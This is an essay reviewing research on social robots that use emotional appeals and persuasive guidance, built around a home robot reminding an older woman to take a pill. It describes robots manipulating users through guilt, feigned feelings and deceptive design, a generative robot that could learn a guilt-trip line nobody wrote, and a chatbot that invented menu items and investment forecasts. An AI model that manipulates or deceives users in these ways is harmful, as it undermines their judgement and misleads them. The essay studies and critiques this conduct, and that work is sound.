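# Emotional appeals and persuasive guidance by robots: the risk of manipulation and when to restrict them

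## When does a robot's influence become manipulation?

A social robot has a body and interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture, touch or facial expression. Shops try them out as greeters. Teachers have used them in classrooms and therapists in sessions with autistic children, and some care homes give people with dementia Paro, a furry robotic seal. Companies also sell social robots for the home, to provide companionship or reminders. Designers deliberately give these robots human manners. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a customer-service robot that smiles to look approachable and a restaurant robot that hesitates before taking a plate away, so that the diner has time to react.

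Hardly anyone minds a robot hesitating over a plate, but people start to object when robots use the same kind of social behavior to change someone's decision. A robot makes an emotional appeal when it tries to influence someone by arousing a feeling such as guilt, sympathy, fear or affection, or by claiming to have such a feeling itself. Persuasive guidance is advice, prompting or directions meant to lead a person to a particular choice or action. Critics tend to call both "manipulation", and any argument about restricting them depends on what that word covers, which philosophers disagree about.

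### One robot and one pill

Suppose an older woman lives alone with a home robot. Every morning at eight, the robot reminds her to take a blood-pressure pill, and most mornings she would rather not, because it makes her dizzy. Her daughter bought the robot and sleeps better when the app shows that her mother has taken the pill. The doctor who prescribed it wants the woman's blood pressure under control. The manufacturer wants evidence that its robot gets people to take their medicine, and wants the family to renew the subscription. None of them means her harm, and their interests overlap with hers a good deal, but not completely.

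The robot could speak to her about the pill in very different ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the robot might say |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives her facts and leaves the weighing to her | "It's eight o'clock. You haven't taken the white pill yet." |
| Persuading | Offers reasons that she can examine and reject | "Your blood pressure went up on the days you skipped it, and that raises your risk of a stroke." |
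| Nudging | Makes one choice easier without closing off the others | "I've put your pill next to your tea." |
| Deceiving | Gives her a belief that the people behind the robot know to be false | "It's only a vitamin." |
| Coercing | Leaves her no acceptable alternative | "I'll unlock the front door once you've taken it." |
| Manipulating | Gets around her judgement, or works on a weak point in it | "After all your daughter does for you, you'd let her lie awake over one pill?" |

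Real sentences rarely fit in just one row, and some of the labels change meaning between disciplines, "persuasion" most of all. Robotics researchers use it broadly. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), on how children behave toward robots, adopts a standard definition of persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". By that definition, the lie about the vitamin and the guilt trip in the last row are both persuasion. Philosophers usually mean rational persuasion, the giving of reasons. So when an engineer describes a robot as persuasive, we learn that it is meant to influence people, but not whether it manipulates them.

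People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people toward better choices, such as putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders point out that the food has to go somewhere, and a robot that brings someone a pill likewise has to put it somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle that he revised in March 2026, has a good answer, which is that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it. Some bumping is inevitable on a crowded subway car, but that does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Whether a nudge manipulates depends on the psychological mechanism it uses, and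 there is no consensus on which mechanisms count as manipulative. Putting tea beside the pill seems harmless enough, since the person can see both and knows why they are there.

Deception is deliberately leading someone to believe something the deceiver knows is untrue, by hiding the truth or showing something false. A robot can deceive without speaking. Berzuk and colleagues point out that a robot may close its eyes, as if it had stopped watching, while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022) describe a milder case in *Human-Social Robots Interaction*. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, often scratches its head before it answers. The gesture fills the time its software needs and makes people think the answer is more considered. Both examples rely on anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human traits to things. In *Towards A Framework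 for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) use the term "anthropomorphic deception" for design that misleads people into treating a machine as having human qualities it lacks.

### What philosophers think manipulation is

In the ethics of technology, the most influential account of manipulation is that it is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". On this view, an influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was moving her. Such influence harms her autonomy because she believes the decision is hers alone when someone else has helped shape it.

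Many ways a robot could influence people might count as manipulation. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face with high-speed cameras while searching her social media history, then adjusts its pitch without any visible sign that it is doing so. They also cite an experiment in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script matched to their cultural background.

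Much of what people ordinarily call manipulation is done openly, which is a difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city too dangerous, keeps telling her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She feels very guilty and cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that Janice was not manipulated, because if she could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she gave in to a bad reason and the decision was hers. This reply is consistent, but it means that guilt trips, nagging and sulking do not count as manipulation, and a talking robot in a kitchen is well placed to use those tactics.

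Klenk's other objection seems to me-proof against this reply.

If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being manipulative once the buyer notices, although he has done nothing differently. Klenk also worries that a society that accepted this view would gradually put more effort into teaching the public to be alert and less into restraining the people who do the influencing. That would leave too much of the responsibility with someone like an eighty-year-old woman alone with a robot.

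A second family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or spoils a person's rational deliberation. A literal reading of "bypasses" wrongly excludes guilt trips, which give the target plenty to think about, while a loose reading includes photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and even appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how something would feel. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) offers a more useful definition. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards; for example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of those standards. Philosophers dispute whether the influencer's view of the standards counts or the objectively correct one. A scripted robot has no view, so the choice is between its designers' view and the objectively correct one.

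Other writers focus on pressure and weakness. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, placed it between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, which is very close to the pill case, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but he takes it to avoid awkwardness and stay on good terms with the doctor. On this account, the doctor manipulates the patient without lying or hiding anything. Repetition also matters, because a reminder that informs the first time becomes pressure by the ninth time in half an hour. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), a review of the research, warns that repeatedly stressing health risks or giving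 negative feedback may leave people feeling guilty or patronised.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates if and only if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. He may still care very much whether the other person has good reasons. The daughter may be right about the pill and want only her mother's good, but she still manipulates if she picks the guilt line simply because it works. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renamed the trait "indifference" because "careless" made people picture someone lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care.

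The account is broad enough to include parents coaxing small children, which Klenk suspects is often permissible. On this view, "manipulative" describes how an influence works and leaves open whether it was wrong. Most philosophers think that manipulation is at least presumptively wrong, and that strong enough reasons can sometimes outweigh the presumption.

### "It would make me happy if you agreed"

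Babel and colleagues discuss a small humanoid robot that told people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, "it would make me happy if you used my guess". Does this open request count as manipulation under the accounts?

On the hidden-influence view, the same sentence from the same robot can manipulate one listener and not another, depending on what each believes. If a listener believes that the robot will be happy, a false belief influences her in a way she cannot easily see, so the influence counts as hidden. If she knows that the robot will not feel happiness but goes along anyway, out of politeness or habit, nothing is hidden and nobody has manipulated her.

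Under Noggle's 1996 account, the line is more clearly manipulative if its designers think the robot feels nothing and wrote the line to make people want to please it. Wanting to please something that cannot be pleased is an emotion that does not suit the situation. The pressure accounts suggest that the line is not manipulative, at least for jelly beans, because people lose nothing by disappointing a robot in a laboratory and most could refuse it without a qualm. A lonely person might lose something by disappointing the robot if it were the only one she had talked to that day.

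For Klenk, whether a robot's sentence is manipulative depends on why its designers chose it. A robot's happiness has no bearing on how many beans are in the jar, so a designer who chose the line about happiness for its effect was indifferent to reasons, whatever the listener believed. In the same experiment, the robot also used a factual line, reporting the count from its computer vision system. On Klenk's view, that line would be manipulative too if the designers had picked it only because facts happened to work best. He accepts that a politician who argues rationally only because argument wins votes is also manipulative. This test would be hard to turn into a rule about robots, since an inspector can't tell from what a robot says why someone chose the words.

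For robots, it is better to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works by getting around a person's judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. This definition covers both tricks and open guilt trips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly points out that joining two things with "or" does not explain what they have in common. That gap does little harm when we are deciding what a robot may say about a pill, because we can still debate which feature of the sentence is objectionable.

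### The robot's feelings and the nurse's

None of this makes an emotional appeal manipulative in itself. Fear of a stroke is appropriate when a stroke is likely, and a robot that frightens the woman a little by describing the risk accurately may help her judge better. The appeal becomes manipulative when the feeling is out of proportion, is unrelated to the choice, or works by making refusal painful.

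A nurse might say, "I'd be worried if you skipped this." Her worry is evidence that skipping it is risky, since people with her training do not usually worry over nothing. The patient may also reasonably care about her feelings. She can abuse both, and the upset doctor in the 1986 example shows that even a sincere feeling can be used to pressure someone. But either the feeling is real or she is lying, and everyone knows what would make her sentence true.

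When a robot expresses a feeling, the first doubt is whether it has that feeling. Babel and colleagues imagine a robot telling a chemotherapy patient, "I'll be very upset if you don't", which is almost word for word what the doctor conveyed. They call a machine's claim to selfhood, at present, "an explicit lie", but this is hard to reconcile with their footnote saying they remain agnostic about AI sentience. Their argument doesn't need the claim that the robot is lying. Its developers did not check whether it gets upset before giving it the sentence, and it would say the sentence either way, so the patient cannot treat the sentence as evidence that the robot is upset. If the manufacturer makes the robot say "I'm worried" when a blood-pressure reading is above some threshold, the sentence does carry information, but "your reading is high" would carry the same information without claiming a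 feeling.

People expect that someone who tries to sway their feelings can be swayed in return. A worried nurse, for example, can be reassured or persuaded. Berzuk and colleagues argue that robots break this expectation because they influence people but lack the human susceptibilities that would let people influence them back.

A robot can also pass on someone else's feelings, as in "Your daughter worries when you miss it." If this is true, the only question is whether it is fair to mention and how often, as with any guilt trip. A robot can convey something similar by drooping its head, but nobody can check whether a gesture is true.

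### Whose intention?

If manipulation requires an intention, a robot that has none cannot manipulate, and any manipulation must come from someone else. That person is often easy to identify. When a robot says something meant to make its user feel guilty, the intention belongs to whoever wrote the line, such as a scriptwriter at the manufacturer or the user's daughter typing into the app. In many laboratory studies, known as Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous, so the words come from the operator or from the researchers who wrote the operator's script.

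Manipulation is harder to judge in generative social robots, whose speech or behaviour comes from a generative AI model instead of a script. Such a robot's software might try different phrasings, keep those that get the person to take the pill, and arrive at the line about the daughter lying awake. Nobody wrote that line, and perhaps nobody at the company has heard it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which is about AI systems in general rather than robots, argues that systems can learn manipulative behaviour in this way without their designers intending it.

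If manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, accidents can count. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a case in which someone accidentally triggers a man's sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a former relationship. That person has bypassed the man's reasoning but surely hasn't manipulated him. Klenk avoids this problem by looking at the function of an influence. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, whether or not any employee intended it, and that function explains the page's design. No such function explains the accidental influence on the man. Klenk admits that the idea must be narrowed to avoid classifying far too much generative AI as manipulative. He suggests comparing the method a system uses with the one it would use if its purpose were to reveal reasons.

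This comparison works fairly well for the pill. A robot built to show the woman her reasons would mention the dizziness and might suggest that she ask the doctor about a different drug. Neither remark would help a robot built to raise the number of pills taken. Her own wishes may not be a fixed standard, however. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot which adapts to a person's preferences also changes them, because people come to want what they are used to doing. Their claim that any change in behaviour brings new preferences is too strong, and their support comes largely from research on people rather than robots. Still, if the woman says after a year that she likes being reminded this way, her approval is weaker evidence against manipulation than it would have been on the first day.

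Responsibility can then depend on how much control each party had over the goal. The manufacturer chose to reward the software for pills taken, and could have chosen a different goal or at least checked what the robot had learned to say. The doctor and the daughter are less responsible. They answer for what they asked the robot to achieve and for leaving it running after they heard how it talks to the patient.

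## How does a robot's behaviour come to affect what a person decides?

A home robot cannot force anyone to take a pill, so if the woman who dislikes her blood-pressure tablet takes it after the robot speaks to her, either she has changed her mind about it or the robot has made it harder to refuse. Researchers who study persuasive robots have a fairly standard explanation of how refusing becomes harder.

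The robot first gives a social cue, such as turning its head toward a person, softening its voice, touching her arm or saying that it worries. People anthropomorphise the robot, reading such cues as signs of a mind almost without trying. Once they treat it as something like a person, they extend ordinary manners to it. They answer when it speaks, feel they owe it something if it has helped them, and don't like to snub it when it seems upset. These manners make it uncomfortable to refuse the robot. Someone who would ignore a pillbox without a second thought feels a little rude ignoring a robot that has waited by the table, looking at her. She may take the tablet to get rid of that feeling, even though her opinion of the tablet hasn't changed.

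A robot's cues can also influence people without making them feel awkward. According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a 1986 theory of persuasion, people weigh arguments carefully when they have the motivation and ability. Otherwise they rely on surface signs such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. A tired listener may believe a robot because its voice is firm. Attitudes formed this way tend to fade sooner, but that hardly matters when the robot is persuading someone to take a daily pill, because it can repeat the appeal each morning.

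Some psychologists reject the split between arguments and surface signs. They think a firm voice is one more piece of evidence, which the listener weighs with everything else. This is reasonable for human speakers, whose confidence usually has some connection with what they know, but a robot's developers can set its voice to sound confident about anything.

### Knowing that it is a machine

People can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one. The best-known evidence for this comes from desktop computers. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had people learn some facts from a computer and then asked them how well it had done. People gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one, much as they might if a human teacher asked them for feedback face to face. The participants were used to computers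 and denied that they would ever be polite to one. In a related experiment, B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people did more work for a computer that had just helped them than for another computer. Nass's group described such results with the phrase "computers are social actors".

Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that "anthropomorphism" was the wrong word for this, because the participants did not believe that the computer had feelings. On their account, people respond mindlessly. Enough social cues trigger a familiar routine, and the person never considers what she knows about machines. The usual explanation of how cues lead to compliance includes a false belief about the robot. If Nass and Moon are right, that step is unnecessary, because the cues can prompt good manners directly. A notice on the robot's chest saying that it has no feelings would then have little effect, since it corrects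 a belief that the person didn't hold.

This well-known finding may not last. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and found that people no longer treated them as if they were human. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology. Robots give off many more social cues than desktop computers, so her result does not show that people will stop being polite to robots. But nearly all the robot experiments described below involved people meeting the robot for the first time, and a robot may influence people much less after they have lived with it for three years.

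### Voice, gaze and gesture

In *Designing Persuasive Robots* (2012), Vijay Chidambaram, Yueh-Hsuan Chiang and Bilge Mutlu tested whether nonverbal cues make a robot more persuasive. Their 32 participants ranked objects by how useful they would be for survival in a desert, and a humanlike robot suggested changes to the ranking. The robot used vocal cues such as intonation, bodily cues such as gaze and gesture, both, or neither. People followed its suggestions more often when it used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues worked better than vocal ones.

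The experiment had only 32 people across four versions of the robot, so its estimate of the size of the effect could easily be wrong. The robot's advice about the desert was no better when it looked at people, but they gave it more weight because of how the robot delivered it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the robot bypassed their judgement, because gaze and gesture also help listeners pay attention and follow what someone is saying. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

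The effect of one cue can also depend on another. Jaap Ham, Raymond Cuijpers and John-John Cabibihan (2015) had Nao, a small humanoid robot, tell 48 people a story about the bad consequences of lying, and then asked them to judge the liar. Listeners judged the liar more in line with the story when the robot looked at them. Gestures made the story more persuasive if the robot was also looking at them, but less persuasive if it wasn't. Perhaps a robot that gestures while looking away seems to be talking to somebody else.

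Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, list other cues that have made robots more persuasive in experiments, including the speed and pitch of the voice, head movements, and smiling or frowning at what the person has just done. But they caution that single features of a message usually have small effects.

### What a body adds

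A voice assistant or an animated face on a tablet can also produce many of these cues, and much more cheaply. The best overview of whether a body adds anything is still Jamy Li's 2015 survey of 33 experiments that compared physical robots with agents on screens. People tended to find a robot more persuasive, and to think better of it, when it was in the room with them than when it appeared on video or an animated character took its place. But they responded in much the same way to a robot and an animated character when both were on a screen, so being in the room matters more than having a body.

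Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) compared how people responded to a humanoid robot in the room and on a live video feed. The robot asked them to move books around an office and to put some in the rubbish bin. People cooperated with the ordinary requests in both cases, but when the robot was physically present, they were more likely to throw the books away and also kept a greater distance from it.

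Li counted how many results favoured physical presence, which doesn't tell us how large the advantage is. Most such experiments also last only a single session. Still, the overall direction of the results fits the politeness account. A person can close a window on a tablet without feeling that she has walked away from someone, but that is harder with a robot standing in front of her.

### When the attempt backfires

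A robot that behaves more socially does not always influence people more. People often resist when they sense that someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose, and may do the opposite to prove that they can. Psychologists call this reactance, and usually measure it by asking people how angry they felt and what objections they thought of.

In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots* (2018), Aimi Ghazali and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology compared an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot with a humanlike face that only spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The robot with more social cues provoked more reactance, and the difference was larger among people who felt involved in the task. This may be because a livelier face makes the robot seem more like someone with an agenda.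 If so, the same anthropomorphism that makes a request hard to refuse also makes pressure easier to recognise.

However, the group's *Pardon the Rude Robot* (2017) reported that social cues reduced reactance when the robot used controlling language. In *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues*, the same group tested a robot that copied the person's head movements and praised them at suitable moments. It aroused less reactance than versions that only copied the movements or that moved and praised at random, and people liked it more, but they did not comply with it more often. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2018) reported that a robot with upturned eyebrows and lips, features that people tend to trust in other people, was more persuasive and met less resistance than one with lowered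 brows and a downturned mouth.

What a robot's cues convey, and whether they respond to the person, seem to matter more than how many cues there are. Designers also cannot assume that people will obey a robot they like.

A robot's manner can also differ from what people expect for its job. Jennifer Goetz, Sara Kiesler and Aaron Powers showed in 2003 that people complied more with a robot whose demeanour matched the seriousness of the task. A playful robot is less likely than a serious one to get someone through an exercise routine, even if she enjoys its company.

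Some persuasive agents provoke little resistance. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) tested four-legged animated characters, not robots, that tried to get people to throw away rubbish, feed the characters or respond to a request about smartphone use. Average reactance, or resistance to pressure, stayed between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between the ways of persuading. Such low scores are less reassuring about manipulation than about comfort, because people have to notice pressure to react against it. An influence that provokes no reactance may be harmless or just well hidden.

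### What language models change

In most robot experiments so far, the researchers chose the robot's words. In Ghazali and colleagues' donation studies, for instance, a hidden person operated a robot that followed a script. Everyone in a given condition heard the same lines, which helps control the experiment but limits what the robot can do. If the woman with the pill says the pill makes her dizzy, a scripted robot can only move on to its next sentence.

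A generative social robot runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text. The model composes each reply during the conversation. If a person mentions dizziness, the robot can ask when it started and argue that the risk of a stroke matters more. Since researchers can no longer script what the robot says, they have begun to vary the information it works from and observe how the robot uses it.

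That is the idea behind Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel's *Knowledge-based Persuasion Model*. In this model, what an agent "knows" shapes how it tries to persuade, and the person's response depends on what she makes of both the message and the agent. "Knowledge" here covers what the language model absorbed in training and whatever its developers supply afterwards, for example in a prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The model divides it into three kinds:

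- *Self-knowledge* is information about the agent's own role, abilities and personality. The pill robot might have instructions to act as a calm and assertive health adviser.
- *User-knowledge* is information about the person, such as her age, her habits and what she said yesterday about her daughter.
- *Context-knowledge* covers the rest of the situation, including the facts about the drug, what time it is and which ways of persuading people tend to work.

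Circumstances such as the robot's appearance, the difficulty of the task and the presence of other people also affect the result.

The model is useful mainly as a plan for experiments. Vonschallen and colleagues call it conceptual and say that researchers have yet to establish the specific relationships in it. The model also uses the word "knowledge" broadly. An instruction to be assertive, for example, could change how an agent persuades without giving it any new information about itself.

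The three researchers suggest that restricting what an agent knows could help to prevent manipulation. Keeping the daughter's worries from the pill robot would give it less material for making the woman feel guilty. But a robot that didn't know about the woman's dizziness would give worse advice, and might press harder for a drug that she should be discussing with her doctor. The same fact about a person can be used in a kind remark or a cruel one, and the model describes how the fact gets into the conversation but not which remark the agent will make.

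### Testing the model

Vonschallen has worked with several groups of colleagues on experiments with generative agents. Only one of the three discussed here used a physically present robot. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) was a pilot study with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid. *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) studied written dialogues about physiotherapy. *Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, June 2026) was the largest of the three and took place online.

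| Study | What people dealt with | People | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy dialogues | Text only | 27 | Whether raters thought the messages would have convinced them |
| Pepper pilot | A physical robot that spoke and gestured | 12 | Changes in how they divided up money, lessons or food |
| Online study | A typed chat with video clips of Pepper | 113 | Changes in how they divided up training time, nutrition or investments |

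In the physiotherapy study, the researchers told ChatGPT-3.5 to act as a social robot collecting a patient for a session. The fictional patient always gave the same four replies, which grew more serious: not in the mood, still not in the mood, a painful knee and finally something like the flu. The researchers generated 14 dialogues, each with different information in the prompt. They left the persuasive strategy to the model, which mostly expressed empathy and described the benefits of physiotherapy. When prompted to be expressive, it also produced the unscripted line "I'm excited to support you throughout the session".

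In all 14 dialogues, the agent stopped pushing once the patient mentioned flu. It was less careful about the knee, and three times it strongly recommended an adjusted session although nothing in its instructions indicated that one existed.

Twenty-seven people then rated each message in five of the dialogues. Prompts for an assertive and expressive personality made the messages seem more convincing. Information about the patient's age and former job also did, but to a smaller extent. Context-knowledge made no significant difference, because knowing the time of day changed little beyond the greeting and the language model had already learned about the benefits of physiotherapy in training.

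How assertive a message seemed was by far the best predictor of how convincing it seemed, with a standardised coefficient of 0.735, against 0.175 for expressiveness. Some of that strength probably comes from the questionnaire, because one of the four statements meant to measure assertiveness, "The message is motivating", is close to a measure of persuasiveness itself. The raters also read about somebody else with a bad knee being asked to get out of bed, rather than being in that situation themselves, and all but one of them had had good experiences of physiotherapy.

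In the Pepper pilot, twelve people divided 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, planned school lessons and put together a meal. After each choice, the robot argued for the option they had given the least to, and they could then change their minds. They changed their choice as the robot suggested in 22 of 36 cases (61%), most often for the meal (9 of 12) and least often for the charities (6 of 12). The robot asked for small changes, typically another ten francs, and complimented people whether or not they agreed with it.

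One participant followed all three of Pepper's suggestions, but said afterwards that she had not found it at all persuasive and described talking to it as "too robot-like". She may have thought the suggestions sensible or gone along to be polite, but either way her opinion of the robot was a poor guide to what she did. Hers is only one case, but it illustrates how little it can help to notice that one is talking to a machine.

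Vonschallen and colleagues varied whether Pepper wore a jacket and glasses, and whether its prompt mentioned them. Each group had only four people, and the results were mixed. People complied most often with the dressed robot whose prompt described its clothes, but those who met the robot without the jacket and glasses moved the largest amounts on average. The pilot had no group that reconsidered its choices without hearing from a robot, so some of the 22 changes might have happened anyway.

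The online study used a similar procedure, with a chatbot called Charlie that looked like Pepper and could play clips of Pepper's gestures. After exclusions, 113 people had 297 conversations with it. They shifted toward Charlie's suggestion in 45.8% of these, and the average shift was 8.6% of the largest possible. The average was 6.4% when Charlie had only basic instructions, 9.3% when it had details of the options, 10.3% when it had a persuasive personality and 11.0% when it had information about the user.

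Information about the user and about the options had statistically significant overall effects, but the personality prompt did not, even though its raw average was higher than that for information about the options. Vonschallen and colleagues attribute this to a weak manipulation or too few participants, and the rest of their analysis supports that explanation. When they left the ratings of Charlie's body language out of the statistical model, the model fitted slightly better, personality had a significant direct effect, and the overall effect of information about the options fell just short of significance. The study supports the claim that information changes how well an agent persuades, but we can't conclude from it with much confidence which kind matters most.

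The difference between the pilot's 61% and the online study's 46% cannot be attributed to Pepper's body, because the decisions, the language models and the participants also differed. Nor can the pilot's average increase of 32% be compared directly with the online study's 8.6%, because the two studies calculated their percentages differently. For example, someone who raises a donation from 30 francs to 40, out of a possible 100, has increased it by a third but has made only a seventh of the largest possible shift.

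Charlie's information about the participants deserves more attention than the average results. In some conditions it included their scores on a questionnaire about how readily they conform to others. The researchers told Charlie to use such information only implicitly, so as not to seem intrusive. The experiment used imaginary budgets, and the participants had filled in the questionnaire themselves. But a shop robot that used personal information in this way would come very close to the hidden influence that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define as manipulation.

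Personal information may not always make a message much more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) ran two online, text-only experiments on political opinions, in which AI-written messages were either tailored to the reader or part of a back-and-forth discussion. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that the AI moderated people's views, but neither tailoring nor discussion seemed to work better than a single basic argument. Political opinions are more settled than a choice between cardio and stretching, so the two results may both be right. Nobody has yet run an adequately sized test with a robot that has personal information about its user and is in the room with her.

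Vonschallen and colleagues also looked at what Charlie wrote to 24 of the participants. When it paid more compliments, people shifted further toward its suggestions and thought better of its messages, but they thought worse of the messages when it expressed more understanding. Flattery may well work, but people's responses could also have shaped what Charlie wrote. A chatbot tends to write "That sounds like a great plan!" to someone who has just agreed with it, and to express understanding to someone who has just refused.

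Charlie also made things up, especially when it lacked details of the options. It recommended smoothies that weren't on the menu and training programmes that weren't in the plan. In the investment conversations, it sometimes quoted growth forecasts for the researchers' fictional companies.

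## Do emotional appeals change choices more than facts do?

If the woman with the blood-pressure tablet says no, her robot could tell her last week's readings or say that it worries about her. Several research groups have tested robots that use one approach or the other. An emotional appeal clearly beat a factual one in only one of the experiments described here, where people guessed how many jelly beans were in a jar. In the others, the two approaches did about equally well, or the researchers didn't compare them directly.

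### How researchers measure influence

Psychologists who study advice often measure influence as a ratio. They ask someone for an estimate, let him hear a suggestion, ask him again, and work out how much of the distance to the suggestion he covered:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (robot's suggestion − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses that a jar holds 500 jelly beans. The robot says 800, and he changes his guess to 620. He moved 120 out of a possible 300, so the ratio is 0.4. It would be 0 if he had ignored the robot and 1 if he had adopted its number. A negative ratio means he moved away from the robot's suggestion. *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, by Alam, Johnston and colleagues, calls this persuasive backfiring.

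The ratio is unreliable when the first guess is close to the suggestion. Someone who guesses 790, hears 800 and settles on 780 has hardly changed her mind, but she scores −1. If her first guess is exactly 800, the ratio is undefined.

It also can't show why people changed their guesses. A second opinion is useful to someone who has no idea how many beans are in the jar, whatever the robot's tone. To measure what an emotional appeal adds, researchers need a comparison group that hears the same number without the appeal.

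Most of the experiments below did not use this ratio. Many choices have no halfway point, so the researchers counted how many people switched. Others measured how long people kept going at a task, or asked them what they would do. So a result of 25% persuaded in one experiment can't be compared directly with a score of 0.4 in another.

### The jelly bean experiments

In the exploratory study *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, engineers at the University of Toronto, compared ten ways for a robot to persuade people to use its guess. They asked 200 people to estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar while two small Nao robots competed to influence each person's answer by suggesting different numbers.

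An article from U of T Engineering describes four of the ten strategies. The emotional robot clutched its hands to its chest as it said its line about being happy. The logical robot cited its computer vision system and repeatedly pointed at the jar as if counting. A critical robot told people they would be idiots not to take its guess, and a friendly one said "please" and "thank you". Saunderson expected the logical robot to win, but the emotional one did slightly better, and some participants said "ooh" and "aww" at it.

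Later accounts of this study disagree about how strong the result was. Saunderson and Nejat wrote only that emotional and logical strategies had "a higher potential for persuasive influence" and deserved more research. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021), in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, report that the study found no differences in persuasiveness between the strategies. But in 2026 Babel, Saunderson and colleagues described the emotional strategy as "significantly more influential" than the logical one, citing the 2019 paper. The cautious reading is better because, with ten strategies and 200 people, only a few dozen can have encountered each strategy, which is enough to pick out promising candidates but not to rank them.

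The stronger claim does fit the follow-up study. In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) tested the two leading strategies, emotional and logical, in the jelly bean game again. One robot used one of these strategies while the other behaved neutrally. The emotional strategy had significantly more influence than both the logical strategy and the neutral behaviour. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which could still be small.

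Age and gender made no significant difference to how far the robots influenced people, but occupation did. People in business, engineering and the physical sciences moved closer to the robots' suggestions than people in the life sciences and humanities. Comparing enough groups will sometimes turn up a difference by chance, so this finding needs repeating before anyone designs robots around it.

The follow-up is the best evidence that a robot's claimed feelings can persuade people more than facts do. However, the logical strategy that Saunderson and Nejat reused from 2019 offered few facts. A robot that mentions its computer vision system is presenting a credential that the listener can't check, and the listener may well doubt that a toddler-sized robot can count beans through glass.

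The task also suited emotional appeals unusually well. Two robots each gave participants a number, and participants had no good way to choose between them. In that situation, people may as well please the robot that says it would be happy. But her dizziness gives the woman with the pill a reason to refuse.

Saunderson told Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that participants recognised that the robot did not have the feelings it described but were still more likely to help it. Nass and Moon's account of mindless politeness would predict this. However, this is an informal observation by the experimenter, so it is weak evidence on its own.

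### Guilt, jokes and energy drinks

Critics worry more about robots that use guilt than about robots that offer to be happy. *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages* (2022) describes an experiment that compared appeals to guilt with humour and plain facts.

The researchers asked 206 undergraduates in Sydney to imagine needing a pick-me-up before their next class. Each student chose between two invented energy drinks, Hyped-Up, which had more sugar, and Energise, which was high in caffeine. A Nao robot then delivered a message and suggested the drink the student had not chosen, while a hidden researcher controlled its lines. In the humorous version, the robot told a joke, giggled and covered its mouth with its hands.

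Students judged the guilt message more manipulative than the humorous one. On a seven-point scale where a higher score meant less manipulative, guilt averaged 4.67 and humour 5.05 (p = 0.034), so even the guilt message scored slightly above the midpoint. Students who heard the guilt message were also less inclined to buy the drink (3.72, against 4.48 for humour).

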